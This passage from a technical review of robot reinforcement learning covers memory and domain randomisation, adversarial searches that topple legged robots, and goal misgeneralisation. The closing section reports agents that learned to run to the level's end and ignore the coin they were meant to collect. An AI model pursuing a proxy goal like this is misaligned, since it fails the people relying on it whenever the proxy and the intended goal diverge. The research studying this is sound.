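Without memory, the standard agents did the task almost as well, but the success rate of every kind of randomised agent fell substantially. The randomised agents were probably using memory to combine several images. They can't have been using it to work out masses or friction, because the physics never varied. In training, all the surfaces changed colour at every timestep, so a single image might show the target or the arm against a confusing background, but the target stayed in the same place throughout. If each image gives a position with a typical error of 8 centimetres (an invented figure), and the errors are independent, averaging four images reduces the error to about 4 centimetres. A standard agent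 has less to gain from this, because its images are all equally clear.

This explanation is untested, and Dai and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from such a result what strategy a network uses. One test would be to freeze the memory of the agents whose colours changed only once per episode. Their successive images share the same confusing background, so combining the images should help less. The published results do not include this test.

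Some of the lost success may come from giving the network unfamiliar frozen values rather than from removing information. The average of many hidden states can be a state that the network never enters, and if a randomised agent's states vary more, their average will be less like any of them.

The result is compatible with the finding that nearly all of these agents still worked with their recurrent layer reset to its initial random weights, because a layer with random weights can still carry information forward. Take a memory of a single number, $h_t=w\,h_{t-1}+x_t$, which starts at 0 and receives the inputs 4 and then 0. It ends at 2 with $w=0.5$ and at 2.8 with $w=0.7$. Both values depend on the first input, so the next layer can still use that information. If we instead freeze the state by holding $h_{t-1}$ constant, the final value no longer depends on the first input. Resetting the weights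 changes how the network stores the past but doesn't necessarily remove it, so an agent can still work after a reset even if freezing its state makes it perform worse.

### What an agent could learn during an episode

When the physics varies between episodes, memory has a further use. Suppose an agent knows which simulators are possible but not which one it is in. Let $b_t(m)$ be the probability of simulator $m$ given everything observed so far. After action $a_t$ leads from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

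$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,P_m(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\sum_k b_t(k)\,P_k(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}$$

where $P_m$ gives the transition probabilities in simulator $m$. For instance, a table may be slippery or rough with equal probability. A gentle nudge makes the puck slide far with probability 0.9 on the slippery table and 0.2 on the rough one (again, invented numbers). After one long slide, the probability of the slippery table is $0.9/(0.9+0.2)\approx0.82$, and after two it is about 0.95. The uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.68 and then to 0.27.

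An ideal agent needs to remember only these probabilities and the current state. Nobody programs the calculation into a recurrent policy, though, and training doesn't directly reward it. Akkaya and colleagues expected something similar to emerge from training a policy with memory on varied enough simulators. They call this emergent meta-learning, meaning that the policy learns during training how to learn about the physics of the particular simulator it is in. Its weights stay fixed during a trial, so any such learning has to happen in the hidden state.

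### Disturbing the robot hand

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" tests whether a policy trained with automatic domain randomisation (ADR) learns about its surroundings during a trial. The policy only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times in a row, in 10,000 simulated trials under each condition. Some conditions included a disturbance after the 10th flip and another after the 30th. If the policy learns about its surroundings, its flips should become faster during a trial, slow down after a disturbance and then speed up again.

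The average time per flip includes only trials that reached all 50 flips. Trials in difficult simulators tend to end early, so including shorter trials would make the average improve over later flips even if the policy did not adapt.

Without any disturbance, the first flip was the slowest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. Not all of this improvement comes from learning, because each trial started with the cube in a random position, and the hand had moved it to a better one by the second flip.

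Erasing the hidden state is the cleanest way to separate the two effects, because it leaves the cube, the hand and the physics as they were. Flips became markedly slower straight afterwards, then sped up again. The slowdown was much smaller than the delay on the first flip, and the policy hardly ever dropped the cube. Memory therefore accounts for part of the 1.6 seconds and the cube's position for another part. (A reset also erases whatever the network was keeping track of about the movement in progress, so even this smaller slowdown may not be due entirely to lost knowledge of the physics.)

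In another condition, Akkaya and colleagues kept the hidden state but drew new values for all the physical parameters. Flips again slowed down and then recovered, but the policy failed more often than after a reset. They suggest that it kept acting in ways suited to the old physics. If so, outdated information in memory caused more failures than having no information.

The last disturbance disabled a randomly chosen joint of the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually became less common. In comparison trials, where a joint was broken from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips. When the joint broke partway through, the policy never quite reached the same performance. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that its memory may have become partly fixed on a working hand, or that it may have had fewer flips in which to learn about the fault. Even with a joint broken from the start, the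 policy never did as well as it did with an intact hand, so the adaptation was incomplete.

The failure rates are weaker evidence of learning than the times, because a failure rate has to include the trials that end in failure. When the program draws new physics, some trials get difficult simulators and soon fail, so the trials that remain are easier. The failure rate would therefore jump and then decline even for a policy with no memory.

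On the real hand, Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after struggling with one face for a while. They suggest that in the second case the hidden state had lost its information about flips after several seconds of input from a nearly motionless cube. But a bad grip could also explain both the struggle and the drop. The team did not count these drops. They also did not measure how well the policy coped when they put a rubber glove on the hand or strapped some of its fingers together, though it still managed several flips and face turns.

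### Reading physical properties from memory

The disturbances show that memory helps, but not what it contains. Akkaya and colleagues therefore trained probes on the policy's memory, each a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. A probe took the sum of the two LSTM states, $z=h+c$, and predicted the probability that a physical parameter, such as cube size, was above a given average value. They recorded the memory after 1, 30, 60 and 120 timesteps of 0.08 seconds each, and tested the probes in simulators with newly drawn parameter values.

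At the start of a trial, the probes were little more accurate than chance. Within seconds, their accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size in both the block task and the Rubik's cube task, but only to 50% to 60% for its mass. Akkaya and colleagues think the difference reflects how much each property matters for the policy, since increasing the cube's size makes its faces harder to turn than increasing its mass does. The probes predicted mass more accurately from the block policy's memory than from the Rubik's cube policy's, which the researchers attribute to the block policy's tendency to toss the block.

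The figures for mass may not show that the agent remembers mass. For size, the average is at or near the middle of the range, so guessing is right about half the time. In the block task, the reported average mass is 78 grams and the range is 23 to 179 grams. If the program drew masses uniformly from this range, as described, 65% of them were above average, so a probe that always answered "heavier" would have been right that often. The corresponding figure for the Rubik's cube is 56%. Akkaya and colleagues may have balanced the two answers in a way they do not report, but without that information, an accuracy of 50% to 60% is no evidence that the memory holds the mass.

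They also trained a probe to predict which of eight equal intervals, each about 2 millimetres wide, contained the cube's size. The entropy of its eight probabilities measures its uncertainty, which is 3 bits when all eight are equally likely. The entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely intervals, so the policy's memory seemed to narrow the size to about half of its range. The speed fits the disturbance experiments, in which the first flip took five to six seconds and later ones were faster.

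The levelling off does not establish Akkaya and colleagues' conclusion that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally. They trained this probe only on memories from 4.8 seconds into a trial, so it may have missed information that the network stored differently later. Entropy also measures how confident a probe is, not whether it is right. A probe that always gave the same interval a probability of 1 would have an entropy of zero, an apparent gain of 3 bits, even though its predictions ignored the memory. The average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct interval, would be a safer measure because it penalises confident mistakes.

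### Do wider ranges produce better memory?

A policy trained on a wider variety of simulators should benefit more from identifying the one it is in. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by probing four block policies for cube size 4.8 seconds into a trial.

| Policy | Entropy of training ranges (nats per dimension) | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR (Small) | −0.881 | 0.68 ± 0.02 |
| ADR (Medium) | −0.135 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
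| ADR (Large) | 0.126 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| ADR (XL) | 0.305 | 0.83 ± 0.01 |

Accuracy rises with the width of the ranges, in the same order as success on the real hand. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, and practice alone could have improved their memory. The comparison also depends on the cube sizes used to test the probes, which the paper does not specify for each policy. If each policy was probed within its own ranges, the narrow ranges contained cubes of more similar size, which are harder to tell apart. If all were probed within the widest ranges, the Small policy was handling cubes of sizes it had never trained with. An experiment could avoid these problems by training policies for equal times on fixed ranges of different widths and probing them all with the same cube sizes.

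### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, not that the policy uses it. Cube size is a difficult case because fingers holding a larger cube are further apart, and the policy receives fingertip positions as input. A recurrent layer that passed on recent fingertip positions would let a probe recover the size even if the policy had never learned to estimate it. An untrained LSTM might do this too, so probing one, or the recent inputs themselves, would show how much of the 80% is due to training.

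A probe can also fail when the information is there but in a form that a small probe can't read. Adding $h$ and $c$ together could remove the information, since a rise in one entry of $h$ can cancel a fall in the same entry of $c$.

Resetting the whole memory slows the policy down, and the probes show that the memory contains information about the cube's size, but neither result shows that the policy slows down because it has lost the size. Showing that the policy uses its size estimate would take an intervention, such as shifting the hidden state in the direction that a probe associates with larger cubes, leaving the real cube unchanged, and checking whether the fingers open wider.

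### What theory guarantees

Mathematical results can tell us what an ideal randomised agent would gain from its memory. Chen and colleagues model each simulator as a decision process, with the same states, actions and rewards as the others but its own transition probabilities. Write $\mathcal{M}^*$ for the one that matches the real world and $\pi_{DR}$ for the policy with the highest average return over all of them. The sim-to-real gap is this policy's shortfall in the real world:

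$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi_{DR}}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

Here $V$ is the expected return over an episode of $H$ steps, and $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy for the real world. In a single decision process, the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. When the agent doesn't know which process it is in, the best action can also depend on what happened earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore allow the policy to use the whole history of states and actions, as a recurrent network can in principle.

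Their main bounds, leaving out constant factors, are as follows.

| Set of simulators | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| $M$ simulators, each pair clearly different somewhere | $DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)\,/\,\delta^4$ |
| $M$ simulators, however similar | $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |
| Infinitely many, varying smoothly near the real one | $D\sqrt{d_eH\log(H\mathcal{N})}\,/\,\nu+L\epsilon$ |

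$S$ is the number of states, and $D$ is an upper limit on the time it takes to get from any state to any other. In the first row, every pair of simulators must have at least one state and action for which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the bound by at least 16, because small differences take many observations to detect.

With a continuous property such as friction, some simulators will be almost identical, and the agent may never identify the right one. It often doesn't need to, since the same action usually suits both. For this case, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that explores optimistically, acting as if the most favourable simulator that still fits its observations were the right one. The policy does well if that simulator is right, and otherwise the worse-than-expected result helps to rule it out. The best randomised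 policy can't be much worse than this one, which gives the second bound. They also prove that for some sets of simulators every policy has a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$, so growth with $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable in general.

In the third row, $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complex the set is, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's return changes as the physics changes. The important quantity is $\nu$, the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. Suppose this requires each of ten independent parameters to fall within a particular tenth of its range. Then $\nu=10^{-10}$, and the bound is ten billion times as large as it would be with $\nu=1$. Doubling the width of all ten ranges would make $\nu$ about a thousand times smaller, and the bound about a thousand times larger.

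### How far the bounds apply to robots

The bounds are too loose to predict anything for typical robot tasks. If each step earns at most 1, no policy can lose more than $H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. With $D=10$, $M=10$ and the constant factor ignored, the second bound only drops below $H$ when an episode has about 1.7 million steps, or 18 hours at 25 steps per second. The episodes in Peng and colleagues' puck experiment had 100 steps. The theory does explain how losses grow, and why an agent needs both randomisation and memory.

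Robots also break several of the assumptions. The limit $D$ means that the agent can recover from anything, but a robot hand that has dropped its cube can't pick it up again. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, as it would for any policy in the worst case. For example, one of two buttons might switch the robot off for good, and which one does so might vary between simulators. Memory doesn't help, because the agent can learn which button is dangerous only by pressing it.

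The theory also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, write that, to their knowledge, every known bound on the gap for domain randomisation requires at least a finite set of actions, and that continuous actions make the analysis much harder. Their own controllers, which swing up and balance a pole on a real cart, can apply any voltage from −10 to 10 V.

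This may be the least serious violation in practice. Dai and colleagues' agents chose among five levels for each direction or joint, giving the Fetch 125 possible actions and the Jaco 15,625. The number of actions does not appear in the first two bounds, and the number of states appears only inside a logarithm. A trainer can therefore round the states and actions to make both sets finite, although the gap is then measured against the best policy that uses the rounded actions.

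The assumption that the real world is one of the simulators is harder to fix. If the simulator leaves out backlash in the gears, no choice of mass and friction will reproduce that backlash exactly.

### Ranges fitted to real data

If recordings of the real robot are available, a trainer can use them to choose the ranges before training and leave less for the agent to work out. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse this approach. The data are $N$ recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The program looks for the distribution of physical parameters $\xi$ that makes the recordings most probable, here a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

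$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\left[P_\xi(s'_i|s_i,a_i)\right]$$

The agent then trains in simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. Under the basic assumptions, large errors become increasingly unlikely. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ change, the estimate converges with probability 1. With unlimited data, the method therefore becomes system identification, and the agent trains in a single, correct simulator with no unknown physics to infer.

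The benefit for transfer follows from the averaging argument behind Chen and colleagues' bounds. If some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, and the simulator that matches the real environment has probability $\nu$, the best randomised policy loses at most $C/\nu$ in that simulator. This bound is $MC$ when $M$ simulators are equally likely, but at most $2C$ when the fitted distribution gives the matching simulator a probability of at least one half. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with enough data, more than half of the fitted probability lies within any chosen distance of the true parameters. Their main theorems do not specify how much data is needed.

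The formula averages over $\xi$ separately for every transition, as if the robot's mass could change from one moment to the next. The fitted spread therefore describes how much variation in $\xi$ helps to explain the recordings, not how uncertain the trainer should be about it. With little data, the fitted distribution could be narrow but centred on the wrong values.

The convergence proof also needs recordings that distinguish the true parameters from all others. If the recordings show only how hard an arm must push to keep a box sliding slowly, a heavy box on a slippery table looks the same as a light box on a rough one. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the estimate approaches the set of all distributions that explain the data equally well, but may not find the right one. They also relax other assumptions, such as the requirement that recordings be independent, as long as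 their statistics stay constant over time. The stronger result assumes smooth physics, which contact between a finger and a cube could violate because a tiny change in size can decide whether they touch.

### Estimating the physics explicitly

A recurrent policy has to discover for itself what is worth remembering. Another design separates the two jobs: an estimator summarises recent experience as a short list of numbers, the context, and the policy receives the context together with the current state. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, compared three ways to train such an estimator $\phi$:

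- Ground truth: $\phi$ learns to output the true parameters, such as mass and friction, which the simulator knows.
- Forward prediction: a second network uses the context to predict the next state, and both networks learn from the prediction error.
- Policy loss: $\phi$ learns from the same objective as the policy, so the context can be anything that leads to better actions.

All three received a set of recent transitions from the same simulator. The baseline, a randomised policy, received only the current state, while an "oracle" policy received the true parameters. The first task was to swing up a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass varied from 0.1 to 2 times their usual values. The table gives average returns over ten training runs for the estimators built on a transformer, a network that weighs the transitions against one another. Returns closer to zero are better.

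| Policy | Length varies | Mass varies | Gravity, length and mass vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −160 | −148 | −384 |
| Ground truth | −212 | −163 | −420 |
| Forward prediction | −240 | −175 | −415 |
| Policy loss | −221 | −165 | −382 |
| Current state only | −348 | −175 | −575 |

Knowing the length helped far more than knowing the mass. When all three properties varied, the estimator trained on the policy loss did as well as the oracle, although it was not given the parameters. Estimators that simply averaged over transitions were less reliable. Giving an estimator more transitions helped little and sometimes lowered the return. With ground-truth training, return fell from −391 with 10 transitions to −432 with 30. Iannotta and colleagues attribute this to the start of each episode, when the policy has to act before the set of transitions is complete, and a larger set takes longer to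 fill.

They then trained policies to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target and tested them on a real Franka arm. The box's mass and its friction with the table and the tool varied in every simulator. In a harder version, its centre of mass also moved by up to 4 centimetres. The real tests used four boxes on three surfaces. Three policies were tested per method, with 60 attempts each.

| Policy | Fixed centre of mass, simulation | Fixed centre of mass, real | Varied centre of mass, simulation | Varied centre of mass, real |
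|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97% | – | 95% | – |
| Ground truth | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Forward prediction | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Policy loss | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |
| Current state only | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |

Forward prediction was the best method on the real robot in both versions. This may be because it rewards the estimator for capturing whatever affects the box's motion, whereas an estimator trained on the true parameters is penalised equally for all errors, whether or not they affect that motion. In the harder version, the other two methods had about the same real success rate as the baseline and lower average returns, which contradicts the abstract's claim that context-aware policies beat the baseline in every setting. The policy-loss method's results also varied widely, as one policy succeeded in 63% of real attempts but the average of the three was 31%.

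Knowing the listed parameters better would solve only part of the problem. With a fixed centre of mass, the baseline reached 93% in simulation against the oracle's 97%, so it had little left to gain there, but it dropped to 69% on the robot. Most of that drop must come from something other than not knowing the mass and friction, probably from features of the real setup that the simulator did not include.

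The study mainly shows that some information about the past can help, as Peng and colleagues had already found with a recurrent policy. It does not show whether explicit estimation is better than implicit memory, because its baseline had no memory. Of Iannotta and colleagues' methods, the estimator trained on the policy loss is the closest to implicit memory, because it learns only from the task, as a recurrent policy does. On the real robot, it was neither consistently better nor consistently worse than the estimator trained on the true parameters. A direct test would add a recurrent policy trained on the same simulators for the same number of steps.

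An explicit estimate is useful in practice because an engineer can compare it with a measured mass or friction. Only the ground-truth method allows this comparison, as the other two produce numbers with no fixed meaning. All three give a single estimate without indicating how certain it is. An ideal agent would need to distinguish a measured friction from a guess, because it is worth nudging the object first only if the friction is a guess. Iannotta and colleagues cite other work that represents the context as a probability distribution over possible physics, but they did not include that approach in their comparison.

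## How do randomised agents still fail?

If dim light or a moved camera confuses a randomised agent, its success rate drops in tests that include those conditions. Two other kinds of failure can leave the average score almost unchanged. A robot may withstand nearly every disturbance but fall over after one particular sequence of small ones. An agent may also have learned the wrong goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in most training episodes. Domain randomisation maximises the average return, so training penalises neither failure much, and random tests seldom reveal either.

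### Training an adversary

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to search for sequences of disturbances that make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall over. The robot's controller stays fixed while a second policy, the adversary, learns to disturb the robot. At every control step, the adversary receives readings of the robot's state and chooses the next disturbance.

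A strong enough push topples any robot, so the search is informative only if the disturbances are realistic. Shi and colleagues chose three kinds that robots encounter in the field and set limits based on field experience. The limits for the more capable of their two main controllers were as follows.

| What the adversary changes | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed commands from the user | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
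| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | an error of 3° about each axis |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The joint readings had no added errors, because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

The adversary also needs a suitable reward. A common choice is the negative of the controller's own reward, but when Shi and colleagues tried this, the adversary did not learn to make the robot fall. A walking controller's reward includes many terms, such as how closely it follows the commanded speed and how little torque it uses. The adversary could lower this reward by making the robot walk badly, whereas a fall would have ended the episode and the penalties with it. They therefore rewarded the adversary for falls directly.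 Its weights $\theta$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

The term $-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step in which the robot has not failed. Falls are rare at first, so the auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ also rewards the adversary for tilting the robot, shaking its body and pushing its joints beyond their torque limits. Without the rewards for tilting and shaking, the adversary still succeeded, but training took 650 rounds instead of 240.

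The last term keeps the disturbances smooth. The norm $\|\theta_i\|_\infty$ measures the size of the weights in layer $i$, and the product over all layers limits how much a small change in the adversary's input can change its output. Without this term, the disturbances tended to jump between their largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

### What random pushes miss

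The first controller was a simple one. It was a small network without memory or terrain sensors, and its training included no random pushes. The robot walked forwards on flat ground in simulation at 0.4 metres per second, and the disturbances were pushes on its body of up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard tests:

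- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength that change direction at random every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

If a robot never falls in 1,000 independent trials with random pushes, we can be 95% confident that its true fall rate is below about 0.3%. But this figure applies only to pushes drawn in the same way, which hardly ever form a well-timed sequence. Suppose that a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each in the right one of four directions. A random sequence of ten has a $(1/4)^{10}$ chance of being right, about one in a million, but an adversary that reacts to the robot's movements can produce the right sequence every time.

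The comparison was not quite even, because the adversary could change its push at every control step, while the standard tests changed theirs at most once every two seconds. Random pushes at the adversary's rate would have been a fairer baseline. Another experiment suggests that speed does not fully explain the adversary's success. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot survived their attacks for averages of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary that changed its output only five times a second, and did not receive the joint readings, toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average.

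### A controller proven in the field

The second controller was much harder to topple. Miki and colleagues had trained it with extensive randomisation for caves and mountains, and a winning team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots underground. It has a recurrent layer and receives measurements of the ground's height, and it rarely fails in the real world.

Shi and colleagues first let the adversary change only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce exact forces on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the combined changes made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. To protect the hardware, they stopped the real trial just before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed upright in both.

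Errors below 2° may still be unsafe despite the second result. The adversary was trained with errors of up to 3° and its output was then reduced. An adversary trained for the smaller range might have found a different sequence that makes the agent fail.

In simulation, no single kind of disturbance within the limits could topple this controller, but every pair could. Testing commands, sensor errors and pushes one at a time would therefore have revealed no weakness. The held-out tests on reaching agents also changed one thing at a time, so they could have missed failures that only combinations cause.

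Controllers that don't use neural networks can have such weaknesses too. The same method toppled a simulated robot run by a model predictive controller, which plans movements by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem using an explicit model of the robot's physics.

### Do random pushes in training help?

The simple controller was trained without pushes, so its weakness is poor evidence about the effects of randomisation. Shi and colleagues therefore trained two further controllers, one with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, and one without pushes. They trained a separate adversary against each controller, then gradually reduced the force each adversary could apply until the robot stayed upright.

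Random pushes in training raised the force an adversary needed to make the robot fall, but the adversary could still do so. After the randomised controller was fine-tuned on episodes with this adversary, a new adversary trained against it needed even more force, most clearly on uneven ground.

The smallest force an adversary needs to topple a robot could serve as a general measure of its controller's robustness, and it is more informative than the absence of falls in random tests. However, if a more skilled adversary could succeed with less force, the measurement overstates the controller's robustness.

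### Fine-tuning against the adversary

Shi and colleagues continued training the field-proven controller with the original randomisation, but gave each episode a 5% chance of using the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because a robot that the adversary topples too often can learn to move too cautiously.

They then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned controller. None succeeded, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot kept its balance better with the fine-tuned controller than with the original. Its normal walking hardly changed, as the average error in following speed commands rose or fell by at most 0.008 metres per second on four kinds of terrain.

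Making 5% of training episodes adversarial can have a large effect because almost all of those episodes are informative at first. In the invented example with ten pushes, ordinary randomisation would produce the harmful sequence about once in a million attempts, while the adversary would produce it in one episode out of twenty. The training objective is still an average, but avoiding this fall would now raise that average noticeably.

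The improvement reliably extends only to weaknesses that the adversary has found. Shi and colleagues showed this with a controller whose training had included pushes from the front and back but not from the sides. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to one side. Fine-tuning made it more robust to those pushes, but a second adversary succeeded by pushing it to the other side. Another round of fine-tuning made it more robust to pushes in both directions. A real controller may have weaknesses that are less obvious than a missing direction, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds it needs. The method can't guarantee that every weakness is found, because an attack may fail either when the controller has no weakness within the limits or when the adversary misses one.

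### How likely are harmful sequences?

Shi and colleagues argue that the risk of such falls in real use is not negligible. They recorded the robot's orientation estimate on a flat indoor floor and compared it with precise measurements from motion-capture cameras. The error peaked at close to 3°, and earlier work had found larger errors on uneven or slippery ground. The adversary's individual values are therefore realistic.

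The adversarial test doesn't establish how often the whole sequence of errors and commands would happen by chance. The adversary sees how the robot is moving and chooses sensor errors and commands to make it fall, whereas ordinary sensor errors aren't chosen that way. But real disturbances aren't independent either. When a foot slips, the robot becomes unsteady and its orientation estimate becomes less accurate. These two problems tend to occur together, so treating them as independent would underestimate the risk.

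Even a very small probability of failure can matter over long use. Suppose a harmful sequence has a one-in-ten-million chance of starting in each second of walking (again an invented figure). A thousand ten-second test runs would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A hundred robots that each walked for 1,000 hours would walk for 360 million seconds between them and fall about 36 times. Engineers could replace the invented figure with an estimate by recording commands and estimation errors in the field and measuring how often they come close to a sequence that the adversary found.

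Training on random disturbances prepares a robot poorly for deliberate interference. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security risks, cites the work of Shi and colleagues as evidence that small, coordinated disturbances can defeat even very good controllers. It also notes that walking robots are less stable in some phases of their stride than in others, which matters to both attackers and defenders.

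### Newer searches for failures

Several studies from 2025 extend the search to other robots and other kinds of failure. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies adversarial training to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The adversary can also disturb the robot's laser scans of the ground. It receives information from the simulator that the robot's policy does not, and its reward encourages it to attack when the robot is already in an unsafe state. A penalty like that of Shi and colleagues keeps its attacks smooth. The paper uses the same approach, without the attacks on terrain measurements, to train policies that imitate whole-body movements.

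*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on a simulated four-legged robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, a choice that had failed for Shi and colleagues. It may have worked this time because the robot's reward is mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for torque. An adversary can't lower such a reward very far without stopping the robot or making it fall.

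An adversary trained this way usually settles on one method of attack, even if the controller has several weaknesses. By changing the weights in the adversary's reward, Shi and colleagues produced three failures: a fall, a collision between the robot's body and its front leg, and an overloaded knee motor. In another simulation, an adversary with information about the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then tripped it there.

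*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses an algorithm that searches for many different terrains on which a controller does badly, instead of only the single worst one. According to the paper, researchers have studied failure cases extensively for self-driving cars, but only a few studies have generated them for legged robots.

### Learning the wrong goal

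All the failures so far are failures of capability, where the robot tries to walk but cannot. An agent can also fail by keeping its skills in new conditions but using them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, an obstacle game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. They used PPO to train agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

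The training was already highly varied. Hilton and colleagues' agents completed almost all new levels after training on equally many, but the coin was in its usual place, so the test can't distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that heads for the end of the level. Randomising the obstacles teaches an agent to cope with them but does not separate two goals that always coincide.

To define the problem formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

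$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path $\tau$ if the agent pursues a goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if the agent follows a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions without any goal, averaged over possible rules. Both averages weight each goal or rule by $\eta$, the probability assigned to it beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

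*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) tests its definition on artificial paths through a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 with a goal and 30 without, so the explanation with a goal was far better. For an agent that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the explanation without a goal. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and the paper notes that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

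The reaching agents that did badly when a red cube was present may be another example. If their arms went to the cube, they had learned to reach for red things instead of the target. Success rates alone can't show whether this happened, because an arm that moved aimlessly would have scored just as badly.

### How often must the coin move?

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. They didn't test any percentage between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have helped.

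A run counted as a failure when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident, so the experiment also measured how often this would happen with an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this comparison predicts. They may have learned to pursue the coin a little, but *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a similar small advantage, 3.63% for its own standard agent, may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

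How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, which they placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. There, the agent kept relying on the cheese's position until the region was quite large.

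Looking inside an agent may not reveal its goal either. In CoinRun, the value function gave high values to images from the end of the level, whether or not they contained a coin, and the highest values just in front of the final wall. But the policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

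### When the average favours the wrong goal

An agent can score higher by pursuing the wrong goal if the levels where that goal fails are rare. As an invented example, suppose the agent is meant to reach a coin that is usually at the end of the level. Running to the end scores 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise. Seeking the coin averages 0.98 wherever the coin is, because the agent has to look for it and occasionally makes a mistake. If the coin is elsewhere in a share $q$ of levels, running to the end averages $1-q$, which is higher than 0.98 when $q$ is below 0.02.

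| Coin elsewhere | Average for running to the end | Average for seeking the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of levels | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
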